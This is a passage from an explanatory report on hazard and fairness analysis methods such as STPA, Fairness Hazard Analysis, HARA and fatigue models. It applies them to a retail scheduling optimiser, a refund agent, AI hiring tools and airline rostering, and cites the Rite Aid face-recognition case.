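The short weeks in U3 could come about when sales fall in February and the forecast correctly reduces a shop's need from 200 shifts a week to 180. All 40 staff earn the same hourly wage, and their contracts guarantee three shifts a week. The optimiser picks the cheapest roster, but every way of sharing out 180 shifts costs the same, and the program happens to break the tie by the order of names in the staff file. The first 30 people keep their five shifts (150 in all) and the last ten get three each (30). Because the order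 of the file never changes, the same ten people lose 40% of their pay every week until sales recover.

In STPA's terms, the cause is an inadequate control algorithm, because the rule for choosing commands leaves something out. The feedback is also inadequate. Head office sees lower wage costs and no empty shifts, which looks like success, and the manager sees a fully staffed shop. If the optimiser shared the cut in shifts evenly, each of the 40 people would average 4.5 shifts a week, or one shift fewer every fortnight.

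The late shift in U6 comes about when an assistant calls in sick on Friday for Sunday's closing shift, which ends at 11 pm. The manager rings round, and a colleague who opens another of the chain's shops at 6 am on Monday agrees to take it. That leaves her seven hours to get home, sleep and get to work. The manager doesn't know this because the screen shows only one shop's roster. The scheduler holds her Monday shift, but nobody designed a way to show it to the manager. The colleague knows about the early start, but says yes because she is one of the ten people on three shifts a week.

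The budget and the tie-break leave some people short of money, and those people are then the most likely to accept a shift they should turn down. An analyst who treated the two problems separately would probably miss this connection.

Turning the scenarios round gives constraints on the system:

- The scheduler must not publish a roster that cuts anyone's hours by more than a stated share of their recent average, unless they asked for fewer.
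- Head office must see every week how many people are on reduced hours, and for how long.
- No change to a shift may take effect if it leaves someone too little rest, counting their shifts at every shop and in both this week's roster and the next.
- When that rule blocks a change, the manager must have another way to fill the shift.

The rule on rest affects what the chain should buy, because extending the rest-period program to manual swaps will not prevent the Sunday problem if the program checks one week at a time. Sunday and Monday belong to different rosters. The last constraint is needed because a program that only refuses the change would leave the shop short of staff (H-4).

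A command can also be right and still fail to take effect. Suppose the manager moves a shift from 2 pm to 10 am with plenty of notice, but the message goes to a phone number the assistant no longer uses, so nobody comes to open the shop. No entry in the table covers this, so analysts using STPA look separately at what can go wrong between a command and the people who must carry it out. A simple remedy is to make the change provisional until the assistant confirms it.

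### What a search for failures would find

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a system's components. For each one, analysts list the ways it can fail, what each failure would do and how likely it is. For the scheduler, they would probably note that the forecast could be wrong, the availability form could lose an entry, and the optimiser could crash or miss its deadline. The chain needs to know about all of these failures, and FMEA is an orderly way to find them.

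It would have trouble with the ten short weeks, though. The forecast was right, the form lost nothing, and the optimiser found the cheapest roster within the rules, as it was meant to. The analyst therefore has no failure to write in the first column, and the analysis doesn't reach the harm. An analyst could add "shares hours unevenly" as a failure mode, but only after realising that the optimiser ought to share them evenly, which nobody had specified. STPA reaches the problem from the other direction, because analysts list lost income as a loss before they look at the optimiser.

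Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They are the method's leading advocates, so their verdict deserves some caution. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) disagrees about cost, and says that expense, rather than doubt about STPA's value, limits its wider use. The paper examines a tool in which a language model does the analysis. Applying STPA to the tool itself revealed new hazards, such as a report being emailed before validation errors are resolved. A chain that used such a tool for its hazard analysis would therefore have to analyse the tool as well as the scheduling system.

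### Trials on AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three AI systems. The first is a statistical model that warns Dutch doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The second sets insulin doses for people with diabetes in Canada, using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The third is text-to-image generators, which artists use for storyboards. The lead author did the analyses. For the sepsis model, she relied mainly on a published paper and a preliminary meeting with the developers, while for the insulin system she met two researchers monthly for eight months.

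The researchers kept the four steps but had to adapt them, and they wrote up the result as a guideline called PHASE. Besides injury, the losses they consider include those of privacy, a patient's comfort and an artist's creativity. They define the system to include the people who build and use a model, because developers can choose the training data but have little control over what the model learns.

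They also found that a system people control can come to control them. The sepsis warning is only advice until a hospital requires doctors to use it, and then it constrains what they do. The same could happen in the shops if head office starts marking managers down for changing rosters. The scheduler would then control the managers, even if the scope statement lets them override it.

Listing unsafe commands needed few changes. PHASE adds loss scenarios in which a model's abilities change, through retraining, an update or wider use, faster than the safeguards around it. This matters more for a scheduler built on a language model than for the optimiser, which changes only when somebody edits its rules or data. All three cases lacked feedback between teams, for example between the people who collected a dataset and those who later trained a model on it.

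The study shows that people can use STPA on AI systems, but it is weaker evidence that they should prefer it. Rismani and colleagues compared it with FMEA on the image generators and judged STPA more structured and better at catching hazards that come from how a company organises its work. However, they were developing an STPA guideline, and they did not measure how many hazards each method missed. That would be hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the hazards.

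In an earlier study, *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues looked specifically at social and ethical harms. They analysed a score that many US states use to flag patients who may misuse prescription drugs, and a face recognition system for the police. For the police system, they listed 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions. Many of those actions were decisions by developers, such as failing to define what success would mean for the people affected.

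Their most interesting result concerns the prescription score. Its stated purpose was to prevent overdoses, but its developers had optimised it to reduce drug diversion, the illegal sale or misuse of prescribed drugs. A patient whom doctors turn away because of a high score may look for more dangerous drugs on the street. Other researchers had needed substantial work to discover this mismatch, but Jatho and colleagues report finding it in the first steps of STPA. The mismatch was already known when they began, so hindsight may have helped them. They also had no direct access to either system and worked from manuals, patents and published research.

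Even so, the question applies easily to rosters. The chain would say the scheduler exists to staff its shops well, but the optimiser minimises wage cost, and that difference causes the ten short weeks.

### A lighter method from New South Wales

A chain that doesn't have time for STPA could start with a scorecard. *AI WHS (work health and safety) Scorecard* (Cebulla, Szpak and colleagues, 2021) provides one, developed with money from New South Wales's workers compensation fund. It is a long table of risks that follows a project from the first idea through the choice of training data and inputs. Each row describes a risk under one of three headings, "human condition", "worker safety" or "oversight", and gives an example of how it could harm workers. The user then rates the consequence and the likelihood to get a risk level.

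In one row of the scorecard, an AI system fills every gap in a roster by giving staff fragmented shifts that are inconvenient and stressful. Another row describes a productivity tool that doesn't account for a worker's childcare. The scorecard also covers questions that an STPA team could easily neglect, such as whether the employer should use AI for the task at all and whether managers will later use a planning tool to punish people.

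The scorecard might well have caught the short weeks. One row covers systems that persistently give some workers a heavier burden than others in the same role, and a user who read it carefully could ask who loses out when demand falls. The scorecard would probably miss the Sunday closing shift, because that hazard arises between two shops and two rosters, and the scorecard has no place to record who directs whom or who knows what.

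Another weakness is that users can enter ratings without any evidence. In the published version, the rostering row has a "significant" consequence and an "unlikely" likelihood. Cebulla and colleagues make clear that these values are only for demonstration, but a real user could enter the same ones. The scorecard is probably most useful before step 1, as a source of losses that managers would not think of.

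### How a poor analysis shows

A reviewer who knows little about the system can often recognise a poor hazard analysis, and the quickest way is to look for feedback. If the analysis shows commands passing from head office to the scheduler to the staff but no information coming back, the analysts have described how the system should work and assumed that it does. The reviewer can pick any command, such as cancelling a shift two hours before it starts, and ask who would find out if it caused harm. At the chain, the shop manager might find out, but head office would not.

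If every scenario begins with a crash, a corrupted file or a careless manager, the analysts have probably done an FMEA, even if they call it STPA. At least some scenarios should be like the ten short weeks, in which the software and the people do what the chain asked of them.

Jatho and colleagues warn that STPA depends on the team's experts much more than conventional methods do, and they credit the one sociologist on their team with improving both of their analyses. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and then compare their lists. For a roster, hourly staff have the most relevant knowledge, and the chain should pay them for their time. An assistant who works at two shops could have described the Sunday closing shift in a minute, including why she said yes, which no log records.

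## Finding hazards of unfair treatment in hiring and customer decisions

The last hazard in the scheduler's table, H-5, is that short weeks or unpopular shifts keep falling on the same group of staff. This unfairness is hard to see in any single decision, because each one may have a plausible reason. It appears when somebody compares groups, and a company that never thought of the hazard has no reason to compare them. Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, is a well-documented example.

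### Rite Aid's only listed risk

From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, later sued the company. According to its complaint (FTC, 2023), the system compared everyone who entered a store with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people and sent an alert to employees' phones when it found a match. For most people on the list, employees were instructed to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

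After a pilot, an internal Rite Aid presentation argued for expanding the programme. The only risk it listed was "media attention and customer acceptance", a risk to the company. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid never assessed the risks to customers, such as a false match that stops someone buying medicine or leads to a wrongful arrest. Yet false matches were common. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single watchlist entry, in over 130 stores across the country.

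According to the complaint, Rite Aid also did not check whether errors fell more heavily on some groups. In one case, employees called the police and asked a Black woman to leave because the software had matched her with a photo they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Rite Aid also gave priority to "urban" stores and those on public transport routes when choosing where to use the system, without considering whom this would affect. About 80% of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas. A store in one of those other areas was about six times as likely to have the system (60/20 divided by 40/80).

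Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years and required it to delete the images and any models derived from them. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*, Rite Aid described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores, while the FTC puts the number in the hundreds.

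### The steps of Fairness Hazard Analysis

Fairness Hazard Analysis (FHA) is a five-step method for finding hazards of unfair treatment before a system goes live. In *Fairness as a First-Class Requirement*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues adapted it from preliminary hazard analysis, which safety engineers use early in a project, when they know what a system is for but not yet how it will work in detail.

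In step A, the analysts draw the workflow as a series of nodes, each a person or program that does something with the case before passing it on. In step B, they go through the nodes and ask whether any of eight root causes could lead to unfair treatment there:

- historical bias, from old records that carry past inequality forward
- training bias, from data that represents some people poorly
- model bias, from an algorithm's simplifications or settings
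- requirements bias, from leaving some people out when deciding what the system must do
- design bias, from choices about the system's structure or interface
- testing bias, from tests that ignore fairness
- cognitive bias, from people's own assumptions
- societal bias, from inequality in the wider world

In step C, the analysts work out what each hazard could lead to and which later nodes it would affect, then agree on its impact and likelihood. In step D, they change the workflow to prevent, detect or make up for unfair outcomes. In step E, they repeat the analysis on the changed workflow, and again whenever the process or the evidence changes.

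*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) defines the ratings more precisely. A moderate impact puts some people at a disadvantage and influences at least one decision. A high impact substantially affects how people are treated or what they get. A critical impact is structural and may break the law. A likely hazard comes from something that happens regularly, while a systemic one is built into the rules. The two ratings combine as follows.

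| Risk | Combinations that produce it |
| --- | --- |
| Critical | A high or critical impact that is systemic |
| High | A critical impact that is possible or likely, a high impact that is likely, or a moderate impact that is systemic |
| Medium-high | A high impact that is possible, or a moderate impact that is likely |
| Medium | A high or critical impact that is rare, a moderate impact that is possible, or a low impact that is likely or systemic |
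| Low | A moderate impact that is rare, or a low impact that is rare or possible |
| None | An impact of "none", at any likelihood |

Under the last row, if the analysts rate a hazard's impact as "none", that judgement alone means the hazard carries no risk, however often it occurs, and nobody has to do anything about it.

### A hiring workflow and its eight hazards

Three of the researchers tried the method on an invented hiring process with four nodes. A data ingestor extracts facts from CVs and the job description. An AI prescreener ranks the applicants. A human recruiter sees the ranking and the CVs and chooses whom to interview. An audit node then stores the records.

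| No. | Node | Hazard | Impact, likelihood | Risk | Change to the workflow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FH1 | Data ingestor | Treats a career break for maternity leave as less experience | High, likely | High | Tell the prescreener to disregard past imbalances, and report them for future hiring |
| FH2 | Data ingestor | Fails to recognise foreign degrees or unusual CVs | High, likely | High | Make applicants use a fixed CV format |
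| FH3 | Data ingestor | Accepts an advert for someone "young and dynamic" | Moderate, possible | Medium-high | Scan adverts for terms that exclude people |
| FH4 | AI prescreener | Favours men because most past hires were men | High, likely | High | Retrain it on balanced synthetic data |
| FH5 | AI prescreener | Scores applicants from higher-ranked universities higher | None, likely | None | No change |
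| FH6 | AI prescreener | Gives the recruiter a ranking without reasons | High, possible | Medium-high | Tell it to write down its reasons |
| FH7 | Human recruiter | Interviews only the top-ranked applicants | High, likely | High | Add a second recruiter, and a discussion when the two disagree |
| FH8 | Human recruiter | Rates people with foreign-sounding names as less suitable | High, likely | High | The same as for FH7 |

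The table is most useful for tracing how an early error spreads. If the ingestor reads a maternity break as missing experience (FH1), the prescreener ranks the applicant low, and a recruiter who looks only at the top of the list (FH7) never opens her CV. Improving the prescreener's training data would not help her, because the error happened before the ranking.

Some of the changes look weak. The second recruiter reviews the same AI shortlist as the first, so both could overlook the same applicant and have no disagreement to discuss. Another change is an instruction to the model to disregard past imbalances, but a safety case would need evidence that the model follows it. Broccia and colleagues simulated the changed workflow, using language models to play both the people and the software, but they give no figures on whether its decisions became fairer.

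The ratings are also rough. The table rates FH3 as medium-high risk, but under the 2026 rules a hazard rated moderate and possible is only medium. The analysts also list no hazards at the audit node, although a log that doesn't record why an applicant lost out could hide all the other hazards. A node-by-node analysis can easily miss this kind of gap in feedback, which STPA looks for directly.

### Should a preference for prestigious universities count as no risk?

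The analysts rated FH5 "none" because the employer wants to favour these applicants. This reasoning has some merit. Selection means treating people differently, and if every criterion were a hazard, the list would be too long to be useful. An employer also knows more than a visiting analyst about what the job requires. One participant in a later evaluation similarly argued that if a job requires an extrovert, an introvert is not qualified. FHA also records the preference in writing, so others can challenge it.

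However, an intended criterion can still exclude a group unlawfully. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma for its better jobs. The requirement excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had not shown that it was related to the work. The Court held that good intentions did not excuse the requirement. Britain's Equality Act 2010 similarly covers criteria that apply to everyone but put people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage. The employer must then justify the criterion as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Under either rule, the employer has to know whom its preference for certain universities excludes and what the preference contributes. It can't establish either by labelling the preference "intended", a label that would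 also fit Rite Aid's decision to put its cameras in "urban" stores.

The hiring example's table lists model bias and training bias as the root causes of FH5, which suggests that the prescreener learned the preference from data. If past hires came mostly from a few universities and were mostly men, the preference could bring back the imbalance that the analysts tried to remove under FH4.

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2025), in *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow*, handled a similar case better. They interviewed two recruiters and a developer about a real recruitment process and traced how information moves from CVs to job offers. The company's matching tool deliberately favours applicants who live near the employer. The researchers still treated this as an open route to discrimination, because where people live can reflect social and ethnic divisions. They recommended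 dropping the rule, adapting it to each vacancy or testing its effects in a simulation. They found no other such route inside the tool, which does not extract the names of universities. They did not measure whether the process was actually biased.

The 2026 version of FHA seems to have moved in this direction. The original allowed a "none" rating for differences that were intentional *or* justified, but the new definition requires them to be intentional, justified and free of fairness concerns. As written, FH5 meets only the first condition. Until the employer supplies evidence for the other two, the analysts should rate the preference like any other hazard. With a moderate impact and a likely occurrence, its risk would be medium-high.

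### Trials with academics and employers

Broccia and colleagues first presented FHA to two focus groups of six academics each, in sessions of about two hours. Seven of the twelve had little or no expertise in fairness. The participants found the method clear and liked that it covered people as well as software, but they worried that the ratings were subjective. One asked how analysts could detect biases they didn't know about. The participants watched a presentation but did not carry out an analysis, so the sessions did not test whether FHA finds hazards.

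The 2026 study, published in August, applied FHA to real hiring at two organisations. One is a machinery manufacturer headquartered in Belgium with about 2,000 staff, and the other is a school with about 150 staff at a Swiss university. The manufacturer's head of human resources and two of the school's HR specialists described how they hire. Two researchers then analysed each process separately, compared notes, and took the results back to the same three people.

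They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 14 at the school. Only four of the 29 involved AI. One was that applicants might prepare with the same language model that the school uses to write its interview questions. An employer that examined only its AI would have missed most of the others, which came from ordinary practices such as appointing student assistants without advertising, reading CVs when tired, or letting senior members dominate a committee.

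The two analysts often found different hazards. At the manufacturer, seven hazards were on both lists, two were only on one analyst's list, and six were only on the other's. At the school, the numbers were six, three and five. These overlaps give a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed, by a method ecologists use to count fish. If one analyst finds *a* hazards, the other finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the total is about *a* × *b* / *m*. That gives 9 × 13 / 7, or about 17, for the manufacturer and 9 × 11 / 6, also about 17, for the school, so the analysts probably missed two or three hazards in each place. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find. A safety case that relies on FHA should therefore use at least two analysts and report how far their lists overlapped.

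The school's HR staff pointed out one omission, the informal personnel arrangements outside the official process, which they called the "messy world around these processes". They also rejected a hazard about missing oversight, because one of them already had the job of oversight. The manufacturer's HR director accepted that the layout of a CV could sway reviewers, but refused to impose a standard template because it would feel like "policing in the first encounter". Most other controls seemed feasible to the HR staff, and the school already had some in place.

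The study gives some evidence that employers can use the results, but it does not show that they are correct. Nobody tried the proposed controls to see whether they made hiring fairer. The researchers did not test the reliability of the impact and likelihood ratings, and they proposed controls for every hazard regardless of its rating. The lead analyst had also led the development of FHA. The manufacturer's feedback session lasted 30 minutes, or two minutes for each hazard and its control. No job applicants took part, although the method is meant to protect them.

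### E-LENS: from a loss to a requirement

FHA produces controls, but it doesn't specify how to check that they work. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, take more care over this. E-LENS is a web platform for building assurance cases about the ethics of AI systems, and they applied it to software that shortlists job applicants. Its requirements come from an adapted version of STPA, with "unethical AI actions" in place of unsafe control actions. One chain from their worked example runs as follows:

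- **Loss:** the system can no longer explain a choice in a way that all users understand.
- **Hazard:** its explanations are wrong.
- **Unethical AI action:** the system gives a wrong explanation.
- **Causal scenario:** the data used to generate the explanation was unsuitable.
- **Constraint:** the system must not give a wrong explanation.
- **Design recommendation:** evaluate how faithful the explanations are, using data similar to the real inputs. An explanation is faithful if the factors it names are the ones that drove the result.
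- **Requirement:** the system confirms that the two sets of data are similar, which testers check from its inputs and outputs alone.

This is good practice in one respect, because anyone who proposes to drop the last requirement can trace it to the loss it is meant to prevent, and each requirement comes with a way to verify it.

None of the eight losses that Zhou and Chen work through is a loss to an applicant, such as missing an interview because of a maternity break. All eight come under the heading of transparency. Four concern missing documentation, one concerns poor communication about the system's limits, and three concern explanations. Applicants also have no category of their own among the seven groups of stakeholders. They could count as members of the general public, but the analysis then leaves that group out.

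An assurance case built on these losses could therefore be complete even if the system discriminates. Suppose the shortlisting software rejects a woman and gives the explanation that an 18-month gap in her employment lowered her score. If that is the true reason, the explanation is faithful and the system meets the requirement. The case would support the claim that the software explains its decisions, but not the claim that those decisions are fair.

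Zhou and Chen want the shortlisting system to be free of gender bias, and their platform can test for it. But they describe this part only briefly, without deriving a requirement from a loss or reporting test results. Starting from a loss such as "a qualified applicant misses an interview because of her sex" and following the same steps would fix this. Explanations would still matter, because they help applicants challenge decisions.

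### Applying FHA to the refund agent

The refund agent illustrates how FHA applies to customer decisions. Its workflow has four nodes: reading the customer's message, finding the policy that applies, deciding, and passing the case to a person if the request is over $200 or the customer appeals. The seven hazards below and their ratings are invented, but a real retailer could well have all seven hazards.

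| No. | Node | Hazard | Root cause | Impact, likelihood | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F-1 | Reading | The agent misunderstands people who write in a second language | Training, testing | Moderate, likely | Medium-high |
| F-2 | Finding the policy | It misses the exception for faulty goods when a customer writes "it stopped" instead of "faulty" | Model | Moderate, likely | Medium-high |
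| F-3 | Finding the policy | The 28 days for returns start at dispatch, so people in remote areas get fewer days | Requirements | Moderate, systemic | High |
| F-4 | Deciding | A name or address in the order record makes the agent doubt a customer's honesty | Historical, training | Critical, possible | High |
| F-5 | Deciding | It pays customers who threaten a bad review and refuses polite ones with the same claim | Model | Moderate, likely | Medium-high |
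| F-6 | Passing to a person | The refusal explains how to appeal in one dense paragraph of English | Design | High, likely | High |
| F-7 | Passing to a person | Staff who review an appeal see the agent's reasons first and defer to them | Cognitive, design | High, possible | Medium-high |

A refusal costs a customer at most $200, so most of the impacts are moderate. F-4 is critical because it could amount to unlawful discrimination. F-6 and F-7 are high because an appeal is the customer's only remedy, and these hazards make appeals harder to get or less likely to succeed.

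F-3 is the retailer's equivalent of the university preference. Somebody chose the dispatch date on purpose, perhaps because the warehouse records it reliably. The agent treats remote customers worse even though it applies the rule correctly every time.

F-1 and F-6 are more harmful together. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 100 fluent writers of English and 200 people who write in a second language. If half of the first group appeal but only a tenth of the second, staff receive 50 appeals from fluent writers and 20 from second-language writers. A retailer that judged the agent by its appeals would conclude that it treats fluent writers worse, even though it wrongly refused twice as many second-language writers. To detect this, the retailer has to check a sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

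The controls can be fairly simple. The retailer can count the 28 days from delivery. It can remove names and addresses from what the agent reads, although a name may remain if the customer signs the message. It can put an appeal button in every refusal, written in the customer's language, and ask reviewers to reach their own view before they see the agent's. For F-1, F-2 and F-5, the agent could turn the message into a short list of facts, such as what went wrong and when, and ask the customer to confirm it. A separate step would then decide using only those facts, not the customer's tone.

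The retailer then has to analyse the new workflow, starting again at step B. The confirmation screen adds a hazard, because a customer who struggles with English may approve a wrong summary. Anyone who reviewed the appeal would then see a summary that the customer had apparently agreed to.

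## Turning hazards into safety goals with measurable limits

The hazard lists for the scheduler and the refund agent do not include how much of each hazard the companies will tolerate. Stating the opposite of a hazard gives a safety goal, but a goal such as "nobody works on too little rest" is too vague to test. It becomes a requirement once somebody adds a number, a unit and an owner. The limits and job titles here are invented.

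| Hazard | Safety goal | Requirement | Unit | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone's shifts leave too little time to rest | Nobody works on too little rest | At least 11 hours between shifts, at any shop, in every roster and after every change | Hours from the end of one shift to the start of the next | Head of operations |
| Evening shifts keep falling on the same group | No group gets a much smaller share of daytime shifts, which staff prefer | Over four weeks, each group's chance of mostly daytime work is at least 80% of the best-off group's | Ratio of two percentages | Head of personnel |
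| A valid refund request stands refused | The agent refuses valid requests only below a stated rate | At most 0.1% of all requests | Wrongful refusals per 10,000 requests | Head of customer service |

The chain can forbid every short gap between shifts because a program can compute the gaps exactly. The retailer can only limit how often the agent misjudges claims such as a kettle arriving broken, because no program can establish for certain whether they are true. The limit on unequal shares has to compare groups over several weeks.

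A limit needs a clear unit as well as a number. If the agent refuses 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly requests, an "error rate of 0.1%" could allow ten wrongful refusals (0.1% of requests) or only one (0.1% of refusals). Similarly, the rest requirement has to count hours from when a shift actually ends. If a closing shift overruns by half an hour, the planned 11 hours of rest become ten and a half, so the next shift has to start later too.

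The owner must be able to change the result. A shop manager would be a poor owner for the rest requirement because she sees only one shop's roster and cannot alter the rest-period program. The head of operations can change both the rosters and the program.

### How carmakers rate a hazard

A company that finds many hazards has to decide which deserve the most work. Carmakers do this with hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a method from ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers rate how badly a fault could injure someone (severity), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous (exposure), and how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm (controllability).

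| Rating | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Nearly everyone avoids harm without trouble |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rarely | At least 99% of drivers avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | At least 90% do |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | 1–10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% do |
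| 4 | (not used) | Over 10% of driving time | (not used) |

The three ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, which sets how strict the design and testing must be. A hazard rated 0 on any of them gets no level, and ordinary quality management is enough. For other hazards, the sum of the ratings gives the same result as the standard's table: 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C, 10 is D, and a total below 7 gets no level.

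*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real ratings from the car industry, includes a case in which a car is slowing down at an urban junction, at 40 km/h, when the motor wrongly pushes it forward. Someone is crossing the road 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated severity 3 and exposure 4, but controllability only 1, because the driver has room to react. The total is 8, which gives level B. Without that room, controllability would be 3 and the level would be D.

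The same steps apply to the Sunday closing shift, which ends seven hours before the assistant working it has to open another shop. She could die driving home, so severity is 3. If a third of the staff drive to work, exposure is 4. Controllability is harder to rate. The nearest equivalent to a driver braking is the chance that the worker notices the problem and gets the decision changed in time. This assistant noticed but accepted the shift because she needed the money, so controllability is 3 and the level is D.

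A short gap in a published roster is less controllable than the 12 days' notice suggests, because staff can only ask for a change. If 60% of them notice the gap and two thirds of those persuade the manager to change it, 40% avoid the harm, far below the 90% needed for a rating of 2. Controllability in a car depends mostly on time and distance, but in a shop it also depends on who can risk objecting, so it differs between two people with the same shift. The chain should assume a rating of 3 until it has records of how many short gaps staff get reversed.

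The severity scale transfers even less well, because it covers only physical injury from a single event. A wrongly refused $80 refund rates 0 and gets no level, and so do 100 of them a month, which together cost customers $96,000 a year. The short weeks in February also rate 0. If the optimiser breaks ties the same way in all 60 shops, 600 people lose 40% of their pay, but an analyst who rates one person's week will not see that. The chain could add a scale for lost income and rate the total over a season as well as the single case. It should keep the two ratings separate, so that many small losses don't rank above one likely death.

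There are also no agreed requirements for each letter outside the car industry, so the chain has to set its own. For example, it could require a check that runs separately from the scheduler for any hazard rated D.

### Can a language model do the rating?

Rating hazards is slow and takes expertise, so companies will be tempted to give the work to a language model. Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a benchmark of 3,000 cases, all about a car that drives forward when it shouldn't. Certified engineers wrote the original analyses. Two reviewers then checked each case and agreed on about 90% of the ratings and texts, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

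The models saw three solved examples and then rated new cases. The best macro-F1 score for the integrity level was 0.261, on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare levels count as much as common ones. A few simple hand-written rules scored 0.171, better than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. On controllability alone, the rules beat 13 of the 18.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning made the most dangerous error more common. Of the cases that the engineers had put at level A, B or C, the models rated 41.0% as needing no level, up from 14.9%. The models also wrote mediocre safety goals. The best average score for keeping the engineers' intention was 0.557 out of 1, given by another language model whose judgements closely tracked those of experts.

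Wu and colleagues conclude that models are better suited to exploring hazards than to rating them. This fits their results on naming the people at risk, where most scores were above 0.9, but fits less well with their results on describing how the hazard arises, where the best score was 0.200. One model's description, for instance, left out that the road ran downhill and that the car in front was 33 metres away.

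The test covered a single fault in cars, and newer models may do better. But the models were weakest at rating controllability, which is also the hardest part of rating a roster. A chain could reasonably use a model to list who a scheduling rule might affect, then leave the ratings to people who know the shops.

### easyJet's safety case for a roster

Airlines have the most experience of arguing that a roster is safe. In April 2005, easyJet became the first major airline to use a safety case to get an exemption from working-time limits, according to *Developing a Safety Management System for Fatigue Related Risks in easyJet* (Stewart, Koornneef and colleagues, 2009).

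British guidance allowed pilots at most three early starts in a row. The existing easyJet roster complied, with three early duties, three late duties and three days off. But pilots had to switch from early to late duties in the middle of a working week, which disrupted their sleep. The airline proposed five early duties, two days off, five late duties and four days off. This broke the limit on early starts but gave pilots two days to adjust before starting late duties.

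easyJet tried the new roster for six months at two bases. Observers on the flight deck recorded crews' errors and how they handled threats such as bad weather. Pilots wore activity watches, kept sleep diaries and took reaction tests on a computer. The researchers also looked at flight recordings, sickness and staff turnover, and ran the rosters through a fatigue model.

Average errors per flight fell from 5.2 to 2.6. On the old roster, crews managed 67% of threats properly on the first day of duty, while on the new one they averaged 96%, with no decline over the working week. The regulator granted the exemption on condition that easyJet set up a system to keep monitoring fatigue. The pilots' union then held a vote on the roster. Of its members, 65% voted, and 93% of those approved it.

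This is unusually good evidence for a roster, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the new pattern. Pilots knew which roster they were on and liked the new one, which may have made them more careful. They also worked fewer days on the new one, ten out of 16 (63%) compared with six out of nine (67%). Stewart had also helped carry out the research the case relied on.

The chain can learn from the kind of evidence easyJet collected. A program can check that every gap between shifts is at least 11 hours, but easyJet's old roster had also passed its legal checks. Stewart and colleagues warn that planners tend to use legal limits as targets. A scheduler that minimises wage cost could do the same, repeatedly switching someone between closing and morning shifts with exactly 11 hours in between. To find out whether people on such a roster are rested, the chain would have to ask them or measure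 their sleep.

easyJet later made the safety case part of routine rostering. In Stewart, Koornneef and colleagues (2009), in *Safety Assurance Process for FRMS*, the fatigue team must make a case before the airline adds any new rostering rule. The managers who own the risk decide whether to adopt it, and planners then write it into the optimiser. The chain could handle the constraints from its own hazard analysis in the same way.

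Australia's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), uses a similar process for approvals. Under CASA's *Fatigue Risk Management System Handbook* (2025), an airline that wants to deviate from the standard limits must identify each deviation, explain the hazards it creates, control them and then collect data on whether the controls work. Bigger deviations need stronger evidence, and a designated level of management must formally accept the remaining risk. Limits can still change after approval. In CASA's example, duty hours that seem reasonable in a mild tropical winter lead to many fatigue reports during the summer storms, so the operator shortens them for that season.

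### What a fatigue score predicts

A biomathematical fatigue model, like the one in easyJet's trial, estimates how tired people on a given roster are likely to be. It uses their working hours and their recorded or predicted sleep times to combine the effects of lost sleep, time awake and the body clock into a score for each part of a shift. A chain could run such a model on every draft roster at little cost.

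US passenger railways have to do something similar. eCFR's *Analysis of work schedules; submissions; FRA review and approval of submissions* approves two fatigue models with different scales. In FAST, lower scores mean more fatigue, and a schedule crosses the threshold if the score is 70 or less for at least 20% of the time worked (96 minutes of an eight-hour shift). In FAID, higher scores mean more fatigue, and the threshold is 72. If a schedule crosses the threshold, the railway must reduce the fatigue risk or show that it needs the schedule and cannot reduce the risk enough.

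Some evidence supports these numbers. *Modelling the Effectiveness of Fatigue Countermeasures in Rail Operations* (Sherry and Philbrick, 2017) cites earlier research linking FAST scores below 70 to more accidents caused by human error. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Procedures for Validation and Calibration of Human Fatigue Models* describes checking FAID against 732 accidents caused by human error and 1,944 others. A valid model should predict the human-error accidents and be unrelated to the others, because driver fatigue doesn't cause faults such as broken rails.

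CASA is more cautious and tells airlines not to use a score to decide whether a duty goes ahead. IATA's *CASA Biomathematical Fatigue Models Guidance Document Summary*, by the airlines' trade association, explains why. The models are good at comparing two rosters, but they cannot show that either is safe. They predict the average for a population, often from data on students or soldiers, and mostly ignore the effects of years of shift work. Fatigue is also an imperfect guide to danger, because people feel most tired between 3 and 5 am, but the risk of accidents and injuries peaks around midnight. IATA adds that any cut-off needs validation in the workplace that uses it, so a shop cannot just adopt the railways' cut-off of 70.

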